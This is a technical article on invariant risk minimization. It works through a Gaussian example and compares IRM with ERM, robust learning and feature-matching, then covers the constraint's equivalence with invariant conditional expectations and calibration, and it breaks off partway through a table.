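# The Invariant Risk Minimization Objective and Its Causal Motivation

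## Learning from several environments: the problem and a running example

Invariant risk minimization (IRM) is a principle for training predictive models on data from several sources that differ in some respect, such as photographs from two countries or patient records from three hospitals. Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues proposed it in *Invariant Risk Minimization* (2019) as a way to separate the patterns that hold in every source from those that hold only in some. IRM is part of the study of out-of-distribution generalization, which concerns predictors that must work on data unlike their training data. Most learning theory instead assumes that training and test examples are drawn independently from the same probability distribution.

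The usual example is a program that distinguishes photographs of cows from photographs of camels. Most cows in the training set stand on green pasture and most camels in a desert. A neural network can then reach a low training error by labeling green scenes "cow" and beige scenes "camel", but it fails on a cow on a beach. According to *Against All Likelihood* (Lopez-Paz, 2026), the network typically learns a simple rule that fits the majority of examples and memorizes the minority that contradict it. Larger models still have this problem. In *Scaling Vision-Language Models Is Not Enough to Mitigate Bias*, Sarridis, Kompatsiaris and Papadopoulos (2026) tested 194 open models on pictures of cars with misleading backgrounds and objects. They found almost no correlation between a model's size and its accuracy on the group of pictures it classified worst.

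Suppose now that the photographs come in two batches, and that 80% of the cow pictures in one batch and 90% in the other show cows on pasture. The link between cows and green backgrounds is strong in both batches, but the difference in its strength is evidence that it may not hold elsewhere. Researchers commonly discard this kind of evidence by shuffling their data. For example, the NIST collection of handwritten digits came from different writers under different conditions, and the makers of the MNIST benchmark shuffled it so that the training and test sets would contain similar mixes of writers. This made the test easier to pass but removed the information about what varied from writer to writer.

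### Environments, risk and the worst case

An environment e is a condition under which inputs X and targets Y are collected. Each environment has its own joint distribution of X and Y. Data exist only for a few training environments, but the predictor must work in a larger set that includes them, called all environments. The risk Rᵉ(f) of a predictor f is its expected loss in environment e. The example below uses the squared loss, so its risk is the average of (Y − f(X))² over the environment's distribution.

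Arjovsky and colleagues judge a predictor by its worst-case risk, the largest risk it has in any environment:

R^OOD(f) = max Rᵉ(f), over all environments e.

In *Out of Distribution Generalization in Machine Learning*, a doctoral thesis that expands on the paper, Arjovsky (2019) considers averaging over environments instead of taking the maximum, but objects that one rarely knows how probable each environment is. Arjovsky also concedes that a very noisy environment can dominate the maximum. Two predictors that do equally well in that environment then count as equal, even if one is worse in an easier environment.

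Empirical risk minimization (ERM), the standard way to train a model, pools the data and chooses the predictor with the lowest average loss. This is sensible if future environments come from the same source as the training environments, in the same proportions. In that case, without further knowledge of how the environments are related, Arjovsky sees little room to improve on ERM's average performance. But ERM can fail when a future environment lies outside the range of the training environments.

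The conditional expectation E[Y | X = x] is the average value of Y among the cases in which X equals x. Under the squared loss, it is the best possible prediction of Y from X. When all variables are jointly Gaussian with mean zero, as they are in the training environments below, it is a linear function that ordinary least-squares regression recovers. A feature is stable if its relation to Y is the same in all environments, and environment-dependent otherwise. In the photographs, the animal's shape is presumably stable and the background color is not.

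### Three variables, two environments

Arjovsky and colleagues work with an example small enough to solve by hand:

- X₁ ~ N(0, σ²)
- Y = X₁ + ε, with ε ~ N(0, σ²)
- X₂ = Y + η, with η ~ N(0, 1)

Here N(0, v) is the Gaussian distribution with mean 0 and variance v, and X₁, ε and η are independent. The task is to predict Y from X₁ and X₂. The two training environments have σ² = 10 and σ² = 20.

These equations are structural, meaning that the right-hand side produces the left-hand side. The equation that produces a variable is its mechanism, and the variables that enter the mechanism directly are its causal parents. X₁ is the only causal parent of Y, and X₂ is an effect of Y. An intervention replaces one or more mechanisms and leaves the rest unchanged. For example, setting X₂ to zero removes its dependence on Y but does not change Y. The set of all environments contains every system that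 results from replacing the equations of X₁ and X₂, or from changing the variance of ε within a finite range.

Within a training environment, three regressions are possible. The slope of a regression on a single variable is its covariance with Y divided by its own variance. X₁ has variance σ² and covariance σ² with Y, so its slope is 1. X₂ has variance 2σ² + 1 and covariance 2σ² with Y, which gives a slope of 2σ²/(2σ² + 1), or σ²/(σ² + ½). For the regression on both variables, with coefficients α₁ and α₂, the least-squares conditions are

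σ²α₁ + σ²α₂ = σ²

σ²α₁ + (2σ² + 1)α₂ = 2σ².

The upper equation gives α₁ + α₂ = 1. Subtracting the upper equation from the lower one gives (σ² + 1)α₂ = σ², so α₂ = σ²/(σ² + 1) and α₁ = 1/(σ² + 1).

| Regression on | Coefficients | σ² = 10 | σ² = 20 | Risk at σ² = 10 and 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X₁ | 1 | 1 | 1 | 10 and 20 |
| X₂ | σ²/(σ² + ½) | 0.952 | 0.976 | 0.952 and 0.976 |
| X₁ and X₂ | 1/(σ² + 1) and σ²/(σ² + 1) | 0.091 and 0.909 | 0.048 and 0.952 | 0.909 and 0.952 |

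(The risks in the lower two rows coincide with the coefficients on X₂. This is no misprint; it happens because η has variance 1.)

Only the regression on X₁ keeps its coefficient. It is also the least accurate of the three in both training environments, with a risk ten to twenty times that of the others. A learner that goes by accuracy alone would therefore use X₂, and only a comparison between environments gives a reason not to. Stability alone is not enough either. A rule that always predicts 0 is the same in both environments, but its risk is 2σ², twice that of Ŷ = X₁.

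### What ERM selects

If ERM pools the two environments with equal weights, the least-squares solution is the same as for a single environment with σ² = 15, the average, because every variance and covariance in the least-squares conditions is linear in σ². The coefficients are 1/16 = 0.0625 on X₁ and 15/16 = 0.9375 on X₂. Because they add up to 1, the prediction error simplifies to 0.0625ε − 0.9375η, and the risk is (σ² + 225)/256. This is about 0.92 when σ² = 10 and 0.96 when σ² = 20, compared with 10 and 20 for the rule Ŷ = X₁.

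An intervention can set X₂ to a constant and leave everything else unchanged. If X₂ is always 0, the ERM predictor reduces to 0.0625X₁, so its predictions are close to 0. If X₂ is always 1,000, the X₂ term adds 937.5 to every prediction.

| Environment | Risk of Ŷ = X₁ | Risk of the ERM predictor |
|---|---|---|
| σ² = 10, X₂ = Y + η | 10 | 0.92 |
| σ² = 20, X₂ = Y + η | 20 | 0.96 |
| σ² = 10, X₂ = 0 | 10 | 18.8 |
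| σ² = 20, X₂ = 0 | 20 | 37.6 |
| σ² = 10, X₂ = 1,000 | 10 | about 879,000 |
| σ² = 20, X₂ = 1,000 | 20 | about 879,000 |

The ranking reverses, and the ERM predictor's risk is unbounded because X₂ can take any value. The same holds for every rule α₁X₁ + α₂X₂ with α₂ ≠ 0. When α₂ = 0, interventions that set X₁ to arbitrarily large values likewise make the risk unbounded unless α₁ = 1. So Ŷ = X₁ is the only rule of this form with a finite worst-case risk, which equals the largest variance that ε may have.

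The reversal can also happen with all three equations intact. The rule Ŷ = X₁ is better when σ² is below about 0.88, because X₁ then tracks Y more closely than X₂ does.

More data would not help ERM here, because the calculation uses exact expectations, as if the sample were infinite. It would help with the photographs. There, as Arjovsky points out, the animal's shape determines the label completely, while the background agrees with it only most of the time, so with enough varied pictures ERM would learn to use the shape even from a single environment. ERM fails on cows on beaches because the data are limited and the models are oversized. In the running example, the environment-dependent feature is the better predictor in training, so a learner has to accept a higher training error to stop using it.

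Choosing the rule whose risk varies least across the training environments would favor the bad rule. The ERM predictor has almost equal risks in the two environments, while the risk of Ŷ = X₁ doubles from one to the other because Y is noisier there. *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation* (2020) proposes a method that penalizes differences between training risks, and reports that the method performs poorly when the noise in Y varies across environments. Invariant causal prediction (ICP), a 2016 method that compares regression residuals, has the same difficulty.

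### Minimizing the worst training risk

If the goal is a low worst-case risk, a natural substitute is robust learning, which minimizes the largest risk among the training environments, possibly after subtracting a baseline rₑ from each so that a noisy environment does not dominate. Arjovsky and colleagues show in their Proposition 2 why this stays close to ERM. Minimizing the largest Rᵉ(f) − rₑ is equivalent to minimizing a number M subject to Rᵉ(f) − rₑ ≤ M in every training environment. Under standard regularity conditions, the solution has non-negative multipliers λₑ for which the weighted sum of the gradients of Rᵉ is zero, and setting the derivative with respect to M to zero makes the multipliers sum to 1. The solution is therefore a stationary point of a weighted average of the training risks. In the running example, a weighted average again replaces σ² with a value between 10 and 20,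 so the coefficient on X₂ lies between 0.909 and 0.952, whatever the baselines. With baselines of zero it is 0.952, the solution for the noisier environment alone, and robust learning relies on X₂ slightly more than ERM does. Using the variance of Y as the baseline, as in earlier work on robust regression, gives a coefficient of 0.909.

Arjovsky describes robust learning as limited to interpolation. It protects against mixtures of the training environments, and an environment with X₂ = 1,000 is not such a mixture. The same limitation appears in Colored MNIST, a set of images of handwritten digits in two classes. The digit's color agrees with the label in 80% and 90% of cases in the two training environments, but in only 10% of cases in the test environment. According to *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation*, a network that minimized the worst training risk classified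 22.3% of the test images correctly, compared with 17.1% for ERM and the 50% expected from guessing.

### Matching feature distributions

Other methods look for a representation Φ, a function that turns the input into features, such that Φ(X) has the same distribution in every environment, and then fit a predictor to those features. This approach comes from domain adaptation, where the aim is to apply a predictor trained in a labeled environment to an unlabeled one. In the running example, it discards X₁, the feature it should keep, because X₁ has variance 10 in one environment and 20 in the other. It also rules out every other nonzero linear combination of X₁ and X₂, because the variance of aX₁ + bX₂ is (a + b)²σ² + b²σ² + b², which is the same at both values of σ² only if a and b are both zero. Some nonlinear features do have the same distribution in both environments, but their relationship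 to Y can still change. For example, X₁ is positive half of the time in both environments, but the average of Y when X₁ is positive is about 2.5 in one and 3.6 in the other.

*On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation* (Zhao, Tachet des Combes and colleagues, 2019) gives an example showing that matching feature distributions across environments can do harm. In one environment, x is uniform between −1 and 0, and the label is 1 when x exceeds −½. In the other, x is uniform between 1 and 2, and the label is 1 when x is below 3/2. The rule "label 1 between −½ and 3/2" is correct in both. Shifting both intervals onto the interval from 0 to 1 makes the two distributions identical, but each point then has opposite labels in the two environments, so the two error rates of any classifier on the shifted feature add up to 1.

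Matching the distribution of features across environments can fail when the label frequencies differ. Suppose that 50% of the labels are 1 in one environment and 90% in the other. Matched features force a classifier to predict 1 equally often in both, so a classifier that is perfect in the balanced environment can be right at most 60% of the time in the other. Arjovsky and colleagues give a ceiling of 20% for this example, which appears to be a mistake, but the objection holds at either figure. Zhao and colleagues prove a general lower bound on the combined error in the two environments whenever the label frequencies differ sufficiently. IRM lets the distribution of the features change and constrains the classifier that acts on them.

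## The constrained objective: one classifier optimal in every environment

IRM builds a predictor w∘Φ from a representation Φ, which maps the input to features, and a classifier w, which maps those features to a prediction. IRM papers call w a classifier even in regression problems. In a neural network, w could be the last layer and Φ everything before it.

The central definition, Definition 3 in the paper by Arjovsky and colleagues, concerns a representation and a set of environments. Φ elicits an invariant predictor w∘Φ across the set if one classifier w is optimal in all of its environments at once:

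w ∈ arg min Rᵉ(w̄∘Φ), over all classifiers w̄, for every environment e in the set.

The arg min is the set of classifiers with the lowest possible risk in environment e when Φ is held fixed. In *Invariant Risk Minimization Games* (2020), Ahuja, Shanmugam and colleagues write the same condition as the inequalities Rᵉ(w∘Φ) ≤ Rᵉ(w̄∘Φ) for every classifier w̄ and every environment e. The definition compares only classifiers that act on the same features, so w∘Φ can satisfy it and still predict much worse than a rule that uses the whole input. The risk of w∘Φ may also differ between environments.

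The exact objective looks for the best predictor of this kind:

minimize Σ Rᵉ(w∘Φ) over Φ and w, summing over the training environments,

subject to w ∈ arg min Rᵉ(w̄∘Φ), for every training environment e.

A pair (Φ, w) is feasible if it satisfies every constraint. ERM minimizes the same sum when it weights the environments equally, so the two methods differ only in the constraints.

The definition assumes that a best classifier exists. Under the logistic loss, a common loss for classification, one may not exist, because if the features completely determine the label, more extreme outputs always lower the loss further. Kamath, Tangella and colleagues (2021), in *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?*, instead require that for each ε > 0 there be a classifier whose risk is within ε of the infimum of the risk in every environment. This problem does not arise with the squared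 loss in the running example.

### Inner and outer problems

An optimization problem is bi-level if its constraints contain further optimization problems. Here, each training environment has an inner problem, which is to find the best classifiers for a given Φ. A candidate Φ is feasible only if at least one classifier w solves the inner problem in every environment. The outer problem is to find the feasible pair (Φ, w) with the lowest summed risk.

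With a single training environment, the exact objective reduces to ERM. If a pair (Φ, w) has the lowest possible risk, no other classifier has lower risk on the same Φ, so the pair satisfies the constraint. The same argument applies to several environments with identical distributions, such as random halves of a shuffled dataset. In the running example, if σ² = 10 is the only training environment, the solution is the regression on both variables, with a risk of 0.909. Adding the environment with σ² = 20 makes that solution infeasible.

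*An Introduction to Bi-level Optimization* (2023) describes IRM as only "BLO-like" (BLO is bi-level optimization) because the inner solution has to serve all the training environments. Yoshida and Slavakis (2025), in *Robust Invariant Representation Learning by Distribution Extrapolation*, also point out that the inner problem does not minimize a combined loss. For example, when Φ = X₂, the best slope is 0.952 in one environment and 0.976 in the other. A slope of 0.968 minimizes the sum of the two risks, but Φ = X₂ is infeasible because no single slope is optimal in both environments.

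Solving the inner problems separately and averaging the results also fails, since the average slope of 0.964 is optimal in neither environment. Zhang, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *What Is Missing in IRM Training and Evaluation?*, tried this kind of averaging in neural networks. They found that the averaged classifier rarely satisfied the optimality condition in the individual environments, so they added a penalty to encourage it to do so. A shared solution can exist even when each inner problem has only one solution. When Φ = X₁, for example, the only optimal slope in each environment is 1. Zhang, Sharma and colleagues state that each inner problem must have more than one solution for a shared one to exist, but having many solutions only makes an overlap easier.

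Ahuja and colleagues recast the constraint as a game. Each environment has its own classifier, and all environments predict with the average of these classifiers. The environments take turns adjusting their own classifiers to minimize their own risk. At a Nash equilibrium, no environment can lower its own risk this way. They prove that the average classifiers at the equilibria yield exactly the invariant predictors across the training environments, as long as sums and multiples of allowed classifiers are also allowed. When Φ = X₁, any two slopes that average 1 form an equilibrium. When Φ = X₂, no equilibrium exists because one environment keeps moving the average to 0.952 and the other keeps moving it back to 0.976, so the two individual slopes drift apart without limit.

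Lopez-Paz calls the bi-level problem of finding Φ non-convex and computationally hard, and *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* (2020) describes it similarly. A gradient-based search can get stuck in local solutions when a problem is non-convex. *Fundamental Computational Limits in Pursuing Invariant Causal Prediction and Invariance-Guided Regularization* (2025) proves a hardness result for a closely related problem, the search for prediction-invariant solutions in linear models. The proof translates 3SAT, a standard hard problem about satisfying logical formulas, into that search. The result applies to the worst case, so small instances can still be easy.

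### Solving the running example

Let the representation be a single linear feature, Φ = aX₁ + bX₂, and let w be a number that multiplies it. An intercept would change nothing, because all the variables have mean zero in training. As in any regression on a single variable, the best w is the covariance of the feature with Y, here σ²(a + 2b), divided by the variance of the feature, here a²σ² + 2abσ² + b²(2σ² + 1). The inner optimum is therefore

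w* = σ²(a + 2b) / [σ²(a² + 2ab + 2b²) + b²].

Dividing the numerator and the denominator by σ² gives

w* = (a + 2b) / [a² + 2ab + 2b² + b²/σ²].

Now σ² appears only in the term b²/σ². This term vanishes if b = 0, and it has no effect if the numerator is zero (a = −2b). In every other case w* is strictly monotonic in σ², so any two different noise levels make Φ infeasible.

If b = 0 and a ≠ 0, the feature is a multiple of X₁, the best classifier is 1/a, and the predictor is X₁. If a = −2b and b ≠ 0, the feature is a multiple of X₂ − 2X₁, which is uncorrelated with Y. The best classifier is 0 in both environments, so every prediction is 0. If a and b are both zero, the feature is always 0, so every w gives the prediction 0.

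A linear representation can have more than one output. If all its outputs are multiples of the same combination of X₁ and X₂, the classifier can use only that one feature. Every other representation has full rank, meaning that a linear function can recover both X₁ and X₂ from its outputs. The classifier can then use any linear rule v₁X₁ + v₂X₂. In each environment, the unique best rule is the regression on both variables. Its coefficients differ between the two environments, so no classifier is optimal in both. Every full-rank Φ is therefore infeasible, including the identity, which leaves the input unchanged.

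| Representation Φ | Best w at σ² = 10 | Best w at σ² = 20 | Feasible predictor | Summed risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X₁ | 1 | 1 | X₁ | 30 |
| X₂ | 0.952 | 0.976 | none | |
| X₁ + X₂ | 0.588 | 0.594 | none | |
| X₂ − 2X₁ | 0 | 0 | 0 | 60 |
| 0 | any | any | 0 | 60 |
| (X₁, X₂) | (0.091, 0.909) | (0.048, 0.952) | none | |

A linear representation can therefore produce only two predictors that are invariant across the two training environments, X₁ and 0. X₁ solves the outer problem because its summed risk is 30, half that of the zero predictor. The ERM predictor's summed risk is about 1.9, so the constraint raises the training risk about sixteenfold. However, X₁ is the only linear predictor with a finite worst-case risk.

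The ERM predictor only slightly violates the constraint. If Φ is the ERM predictor, 0.0625X₁ + 0.9375X₂, the best w is 0.985 in one environment and 1.008 in the other. Using w = 1 in both raises the risk above the optimum by 0.004 and 0.002, respectively. A constraint with a tolerance of 0.005, which one might add to allow for sampling error, would therefore admit the ERM predictor, and the outer problem would select it over X₁ because its objective value is much lower.

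### Why the outer risk is needed

The zero predictor satisfies the constraint, and only the summed risk rules it out. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a theoretical treatment of deep learning, lists collapse to invariant but uninformative features as one way invariant training can fail.

However, a constant representation is not always feasible. If the classifier can be any function, the optimal one for a constant feature predicts the average of Y, so the representation is feasible only if Y has the same average in every training environment. In the running example, that average is 0 in every environment.

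Kamath and colleagues solve a second example completely, with classification in place of regression. The label Y is 1 or −1 with equal probability. X₁ and X₂ are copies of the label with random sign errors. The error rate of X₁ is the same in all environments, while that of X₂ varies. There are only four possible inputs, so if w may be any function, all that matters about Φ is which inputs it maps to the same value. Kamath and colleagues compute the average label for each of the 15 non-empty groups of inputs. Only three kinds of representation turn out to be feasible:

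- Φ keeps X₁ and drops X₂.
- Φ maps all four inputs to the same value.
- Φ keeps only the product X₁X₂, which records whether the two copies agree.

The last two both lead to the prediction 0, since knowing whether the copies agree doesn't help predict the sign of Y. With an error rate of 25% in X₁, the rule based on X₁ has a loss (half the mean squared error) of 0.375 in every environment, compared with 0.5 for the zero predictor. The rule based on X₁ is therefore optimal under the exact objective here as well.

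### One predictor, many factorizations

Feasibility is a property of the pair (Φ, w), and the same predictor can come from many pairs. Arjovsky and colleagues point out that for any invertible function Ψ,

w∘Φ = (w∘Ψ⁻¹)∘(Ψ∘Φ).

The representation may apply Ψ as long as the classifier undoes it. For example, the feature X₁ with w = 1 and the feature 5X₁ with w = 0.2 both give the predictor X₁, and both pairs are feasible. The identity representation with w = (1, 0) gives the same predictor, but that pair is infeasible because each environment has a better classifier on top of the identity. A predictor therefore counts as invariant if at least one of its factorizations is feasible. For this reason, Ahuja and colleagues distinguish the set of feasible pairs from the set of predictors those pairs produce.

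When the representation and the classifier w are both unrestricted, the factorization is unnecessary. Any invariant predictor f can serve as its own representation, with a classifier that returns f(X) unchanged. No other function of f(X) can do better in any environment, because it would also be a function of the original representation, on which w was already optimal. Kamath and colleagues therefore rewrite the exact objective as minimizing the summed training risk over all predictors that are invariant across the training environments.

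### The feasible set depends on the allowed functions

In practice, Φ and w come from restricted classes, such as linear functions or networks of a given size, and both of Ahuja and colleagues' sets depend on these classes. In the running example, the representation Φ = X₁³ is feasible if the classifier may be any function, because it can take the cube root and recover X₁. If the classifier can only multiply by a number, the best number is E[X₁³Y]/E[X₁⁶] = 3σ⁴/15σ⁶ = 1/(5σ²), which is 0.02 in one environment and 0.01 in the other. The representation is therefore infeasible, even though it contains all the information in X₁.

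Restricting the classifier can also make an infeasible representation feasible. Suppose that Y averages 1 in one environment and 3 in another. The representation Φ = 0 is infeasible for unrestricted classifiers because the optimal one predicts 1 in the first environment and 3 in the second. A linear classifier without an intercept can only output 0, so every such classifier is optimal and Φ = 0 becomes feasible. Arjovsky and colleagues rely on the risk term to reject such null predictors. They leave open whether the risk term and a linear version of the constraint would together reject all other non-invariant predictors.

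If Φ is unrestricted, limiting w to linear functions can add predictors to the set that counts as invariant but cannot remove any. Kamath and colleagues prove this by moving w into the representation, as above. In the running example, the predictor X₁ still counts as invariant because Φ can output X₁ directly instead of X₁³.

The class allowed for Φ must also contain functions that discard information. Ahuja and colleagues prove that if every allowed Φ is invertible, then under certain conditions one can fix Φ to the identity and still find every invariant predictor. One condition is that such a predictor exists. None exists in the running example, because an invertible Φ keeps both variables and the best prediction from both differs between the environments.

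### A small dependence on X₂ is enough to lose feasibility

Arjovsky and colleagues use the representation Φ = diag(1, c) to show how abruptly feasibility can disappear. It keeps X₁ as it is and multiplies X₂ by c, so the features are (X₁, cX₂). When c = 0, X₂ is gone and w = (1, 0) is optimal in both environments. One might expect a tiny value of c to be almost as good. But as long as c is not zero, the classifier can undo the shrinkage by giving the second feature a large weight. The best classifier is

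w* = (1/(σ² + 1), σ²/(c(σ² + 1))).

| c | Best w at σ² = 10 | Best w at σ² = 20 | Squared distance from (1, 0) at σ² = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0.091, 0.909) | (0.048, 0.952) | 1.65 |
| 0.1 | (0.091, 9.09) | (0.048, 9.52) | 83.5 |
| 0.01 | (0.091, 90.9) | (0.048, 95.2) | 8,265 |
| 0 | (1, any) | (1, any) | 0 |

If c is not 0, no classifier is optimal in both environments. The best w in each environment gives the regression on both variables, whatever the value of c. At σ² = 10, this regression has risk 0.909 and w = (1, 0) has risk 10, whether c is 1 or one millionth. So a representation that has almost eliminated X₂ is no closer to satisfying the constraint, if closeness is measured by how much a better classifier could reduce the risk.

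This makes the distance between w and the best classifier a poor guide for training. The distance grows without bound as c approaches 0, then drops to zero at c = 0. Arjovsky and colleagues report that even strong regularization of the regression did not fix the problem. The distance also falls as c grows and X₂ gains influence on the features, when it should rise. With w = (1, 0), it levels off at a squared distance of 0.83 for σ² = 10, although they write that it approaches zero as c becomes very large.

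A better-behaved measure is the amount by which w violates the least-squares equations. For w = (1, 0), the squared violation is c²σ⁴, which shrinks smoothly to zero with c. However, multiplying Φ by a small number γ and dividing w by γ leaves the predictor unchanged but multiplies the squared violation by γ², so a learner could make the violation arbitrarily small without becoming any more invariant. Fixing w in advance prevents this rescaling.

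Practical implementations, including the text classifiers in *Disentangling Spurious Correlations* (2026), therefore replace the constraint with IRMv1, which fixes the classifier at 1 and penalizes the squared gradient of each environment's risk with respect to it. IRMv1 and the exact objective can produce different predictors. In a two-copy example, X₁ has an error rate of 10%, while X₂ has error rates of 20% and 25% in training and 90% in the test environment. Kamath and colleagues find a test loss of 0.18 for the exact objective, 0.28 for ERM, and 0.38 for the predictor that IRMv1 approaches as its penalty weight grows.

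## Why the constraint means invariance of conditional expectations

The exact objective states its constraint in terms of classifiers and their risks. For the usual loss functions, this is equivalent to requiring that the average of Y among cases with the same features not depend on the environment. Arjovsky and colleagues assert this equivalence right after their definition, and Kamath and colleagues prove it.

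Write mₑ(h) for E[Y | Φ(X) = h] in environment e, the average of Y among the cases whose features equal h. Suppose that the loss is the squared loss, or the logistic loss with labels 1 and −1, and that w may be any function. Then Φ elicits an invariant predictor across a set of environments if and only if

mₑ(h) = mₑ′(h), for any two environments e and e′ in the set and every h that both can produce.

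### The proof

Under the squared loss, the risk in environment e splits into two parts:

Rᵉ(w∘Φ) = E[(Y − mₑ(Φ(X)))²] + E[(mₑ(Φ(X)) − w(Φ(X)))²].

The cross term vanishes because Y − mₑ(Φ(X)) averages to zero among cases with the same features. The first part does not depend on w. The second is never negative, and is zero exactly when w(h) = mₑ(h) for every h that occurs in the environment (except on a set of probability zero, here and throughout). So a classifier is optimal in environment e if and only if it outputs the conditional expectation there.

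If one w is optimal in both e and e′, then mₑ(h) = w(h) = mₑ′(h) wherever both environments produce h. Conversely, if the conditional expectations agree, let w(h) be their common value. If only one environment produces h, w(h) is that environment's conditional expectation, and if none does, w(h) can be any number. This w equals mₑ wherever e produces h, so it is optimal in every environment.

For the logistic loss, let c be the output of w at h, and let p be the probability that Y = 1 given h. The expected loss is

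p log(1 + e⁻ᶜ) + (1 − p) log(1 + eᶜ),

and its derivative with respect to c is 1/(1 + e⁻ᶜ) − p. The best output is therefore c = log(p/(1 − p)). Since the labels are 1 and −1, mₑ(h) = 2p − 1, and the best output can also be written as log((1 + mₑ(h))/(1 − mₑ(h))). This function is strictly increasing, so two environments have the same best output exactly when they have the same conditional expectation.

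In the running example, the average of Y given X₁ = h is h in both environments. Given X₂ = h, it is 0.952h in one and 0.976h in the other, which is why Φ = X₂ is infeasible.

### Where the proof uses its premises

The proof needs a loss that the conditional mean minimizes. It does not cover the absolute loss |Y − w|, which the median minimizes. Suppose that, for some h, Y is always 0 in one environment, while in the other it is 3 with probability ¼ and −1 with probability ¾. The mean is 0 in both, but the medians are 0 and −1, so no single output is optimal in both environments under the absolute loss. The mean minimizes every expected Bregman divergence, including the squared loss and the Kullback–Leibler divergence. *When can we formulate the Out-of-Distribution Generalization problem as an invariance problem?* (Koyama and Yamaguchi, 2020) takes its losses from this family.

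The proof also requires an unrestricted w, because w(h) is chosen separately for each h. If w is restricted to linear functions, it is optimal among them whenever its errors are uncorrelated with the features, so the restriction enlarges the set of invariant predictors when Φ is unrestricted.

Finally, a best classifier must exist. If the features determine the label, mₑ(h) is 1 or −1 and the best logistic output is infinite, so Kamath and colleagues use a definition with a tolerance ε. They point out that the squared loss can have a similar problem when w comes from a restricted class. Some classes used in kernel methods contain functions arbitrarily close to the conditional expectation but not the conditional expectation itself.

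### The condition is empty without overlap

The equivalence requires conditional expectations to match only at feature values that can occur in both environments. Patel (2026) makes the same point about sets of variables in *What Environment Invariance Identifies*: an environment's conditional distribution is unconstrained where that environment places no probability. This limitation doesn't affect the running example, because Gaussian variables can take any value in either environment.

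One extra input is enough to change that. Suppose that the data also contain X₃, which is always 10 in the environment with σ² = 10 and always 20 in the other. A representation that keeps all three variables never produces the same value in both environments, so it satisfies the condition automatically. An unrestricted classifier can read σ² from X₃ and output

(X₁ + X₃X₂)/(X₃ + 1),

which is the best regression on X₁ and X₂ in each environment. Its summed risk is 0.909 + 0.952 = 1.86, compared with 30 for Ŷ = X₁. The exact objective would select it, although it puts a weight of more than 0.9 on X₂ and fails when an intervention sets X₂ to 1,000.

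Real data can contain such inputs. Technicians put marks on X-ray images, for example. If each hospital has its own mark, a flexible network that keeps the mark in its features can satisfy the constraint without learning anything stable.

Arjovsky and colleagues see two ways to deal with inputs that do not overlap between environments. One is to map them to features that do, which risks the problems of matching feature distributions, and the other is to assume that w is simple. Suppose inputs range from 0 to 1 in one environment, where Y = X, and from 1 to 2 in the other, where Y = 2X. With Φ(X) = X, an unrestricted w can be optimal in both environments, but a linear w cannot, because the best slope is 1 in the first and 2 in the second. The constraint therefore rules out this Φ if w must be linear, but not if w is unrestricted. Without overlap, however, the data cannot show whether a single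 linear rule should hold across both ranges.

### Invariance as calibration

For the squared loss, the condition can also be stated without Φ and w. If both are unrestricted, a predictor f is invariant across a set of environments exactly when

E[Y | f(X) = α] = α, for every value α that f outputs, in every environment.

This property is called calibration. Among the cases for which a calibrated predictor outputs 5, the average of Y is 5.

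To show that invariance implies calibration, let f = w∘Φ with w optimal in every environment. By the proof above, f(X) = E[Y | Φ(X)] in each environment. Averaging both sides over all cases with f(X) = α gives α = E[Y | f(X) = α], which is calibration. For the converse, use f itself as the representation and let w return its input unchanged. If f is calibrated in every environment, this w outputs the conditional expectation of Y given f(X) in each one, so w is optimal in all of them.

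The ERM predictor from the running example is calibrated on the pooled data but not within each environment. When it predicts 100, the average of Y is 98.5 in one environment and 100.8 in the other. When Ŷ = X₁ predicts 100, the average of Y is 100 in both.

Wald, Feder and colleagues (2021) develop this connection in *On Calibration and Out-of-domain Generalization*. In their example, a classifier gives a group of patients a 90% probability of being ill, but 85% of such patients are ill in one hospital and 95% in another. This difference suggests that the classifier relies on an unstable feature. They show that if E[Y | f(X) = α] is the same in all environments but not equal to α, a single correction g makes g∘f calibrated in every environment without raising the mean squared error in any of them. For example, halving the predictor 2X₁ makes it calibrated.

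A predictor can be calibrated without being accurate. In a single environment, for example, a constant prediction of E[Y] is perfectly calibrated. Wald and colleagues therefore combine calibration with an ordinary loss, just as the exact objective combines its constraint with the summed risk.

The restatement is useful in practice because calibration error is easy to measure. Wald and colleagues trained 100 networks with each of three methods on Colored MNIST. Average calibration error in the training environments had a correlation of −0.92 with accuracy under the changed colors, compared with −0.59 for the IRMv1 penalty. They also fine-tuned networks that detect tumors in tissue images, using a penalty on miscalibration in each training hospital. Average accuracy in an unseen hospital rose from 66.7% to 75.8% for networks trained with ERM, and from 70.9% to 74.0% for networks trained with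 IRM. The size of the ERM gain is uncertain because accuracy across the four ERM runs had a standard deviation of 14 points before fine-tuning.

*CRIC* (Tang and Liu, 2024) uses a cruder measure, which compares average predictions after reweighting the inputs of one environment to resemble those of another. Invariance implies that these averages agree, but they can also agree when invariance fails. In the running example, all of them are 0 by symmetry, even for the infeasible representation Φ = X₂.

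*Bridging Multicalibration and Out-of-distribution Generalization Beyond Covariate Shift* goes in the opposite direction and asks for more than calibration.

The 2024 paper studies multicalibration, which requires a predictor to stay calibrated when the examples are reweighted by any function from a chosen class. It proves that for a suitable class, a multicalibrated predictor is also invariant.

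### The two-bit example in full

The equivalence makes it easy to check every representation in the two-bit example of Kamath and colleagues, where X₁ and X₂ are copies of a balanced label Y with random sign errors. X₁ has the wrong sign with probability 0.25 in every environment, while X₂ does with probability 0.1 in one training environment and 0.2 in the other. The example is a simplified Colored MNIST in which X₁ represents the digit and X₂ its color.

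The average label for a given input follows from Bayes' rule. Take the input (1, 1) when X₂ has an error rate of 0.1. If Y = 1, both bits are correct, which has probability 0.75 × 0.9 = 0.675. If Y = −1, both are wrong, which has probability 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.025. The average label is therefore (0.675 − 0.025)/(0.675 + 0.025) = 0.929. The other inputs work the same way:

| Input (X₁, X₂) | Average label, error rate 0.1 | Average label, error rate 0.2 |
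|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 0.929 | 0.846 |
| (1, −1) | −0.5 | −0.143 |
| (−1, 1) | 0.5 | 0.143 |
| (−1, −1) | −0.929 | −0.846 |

Only the way Φ groups the four inputs matters, and there are 15 ways to divide them into groups. The table rules out every division that leaves an input in a group of its own, because each input's average label differs between the environments. That eliminates 11 of the 15. The remaining four either put all the inputs together or split them into two pairs:

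| What Φ keeps | Average labels, error rate 0.1 | Average labels, error rate 0.2 | Invariant predictor |
|---|---|---|---|
| X₁ | 0.5 and −0.5 | 0.5 and −0.5 | 0.5·X₁ |
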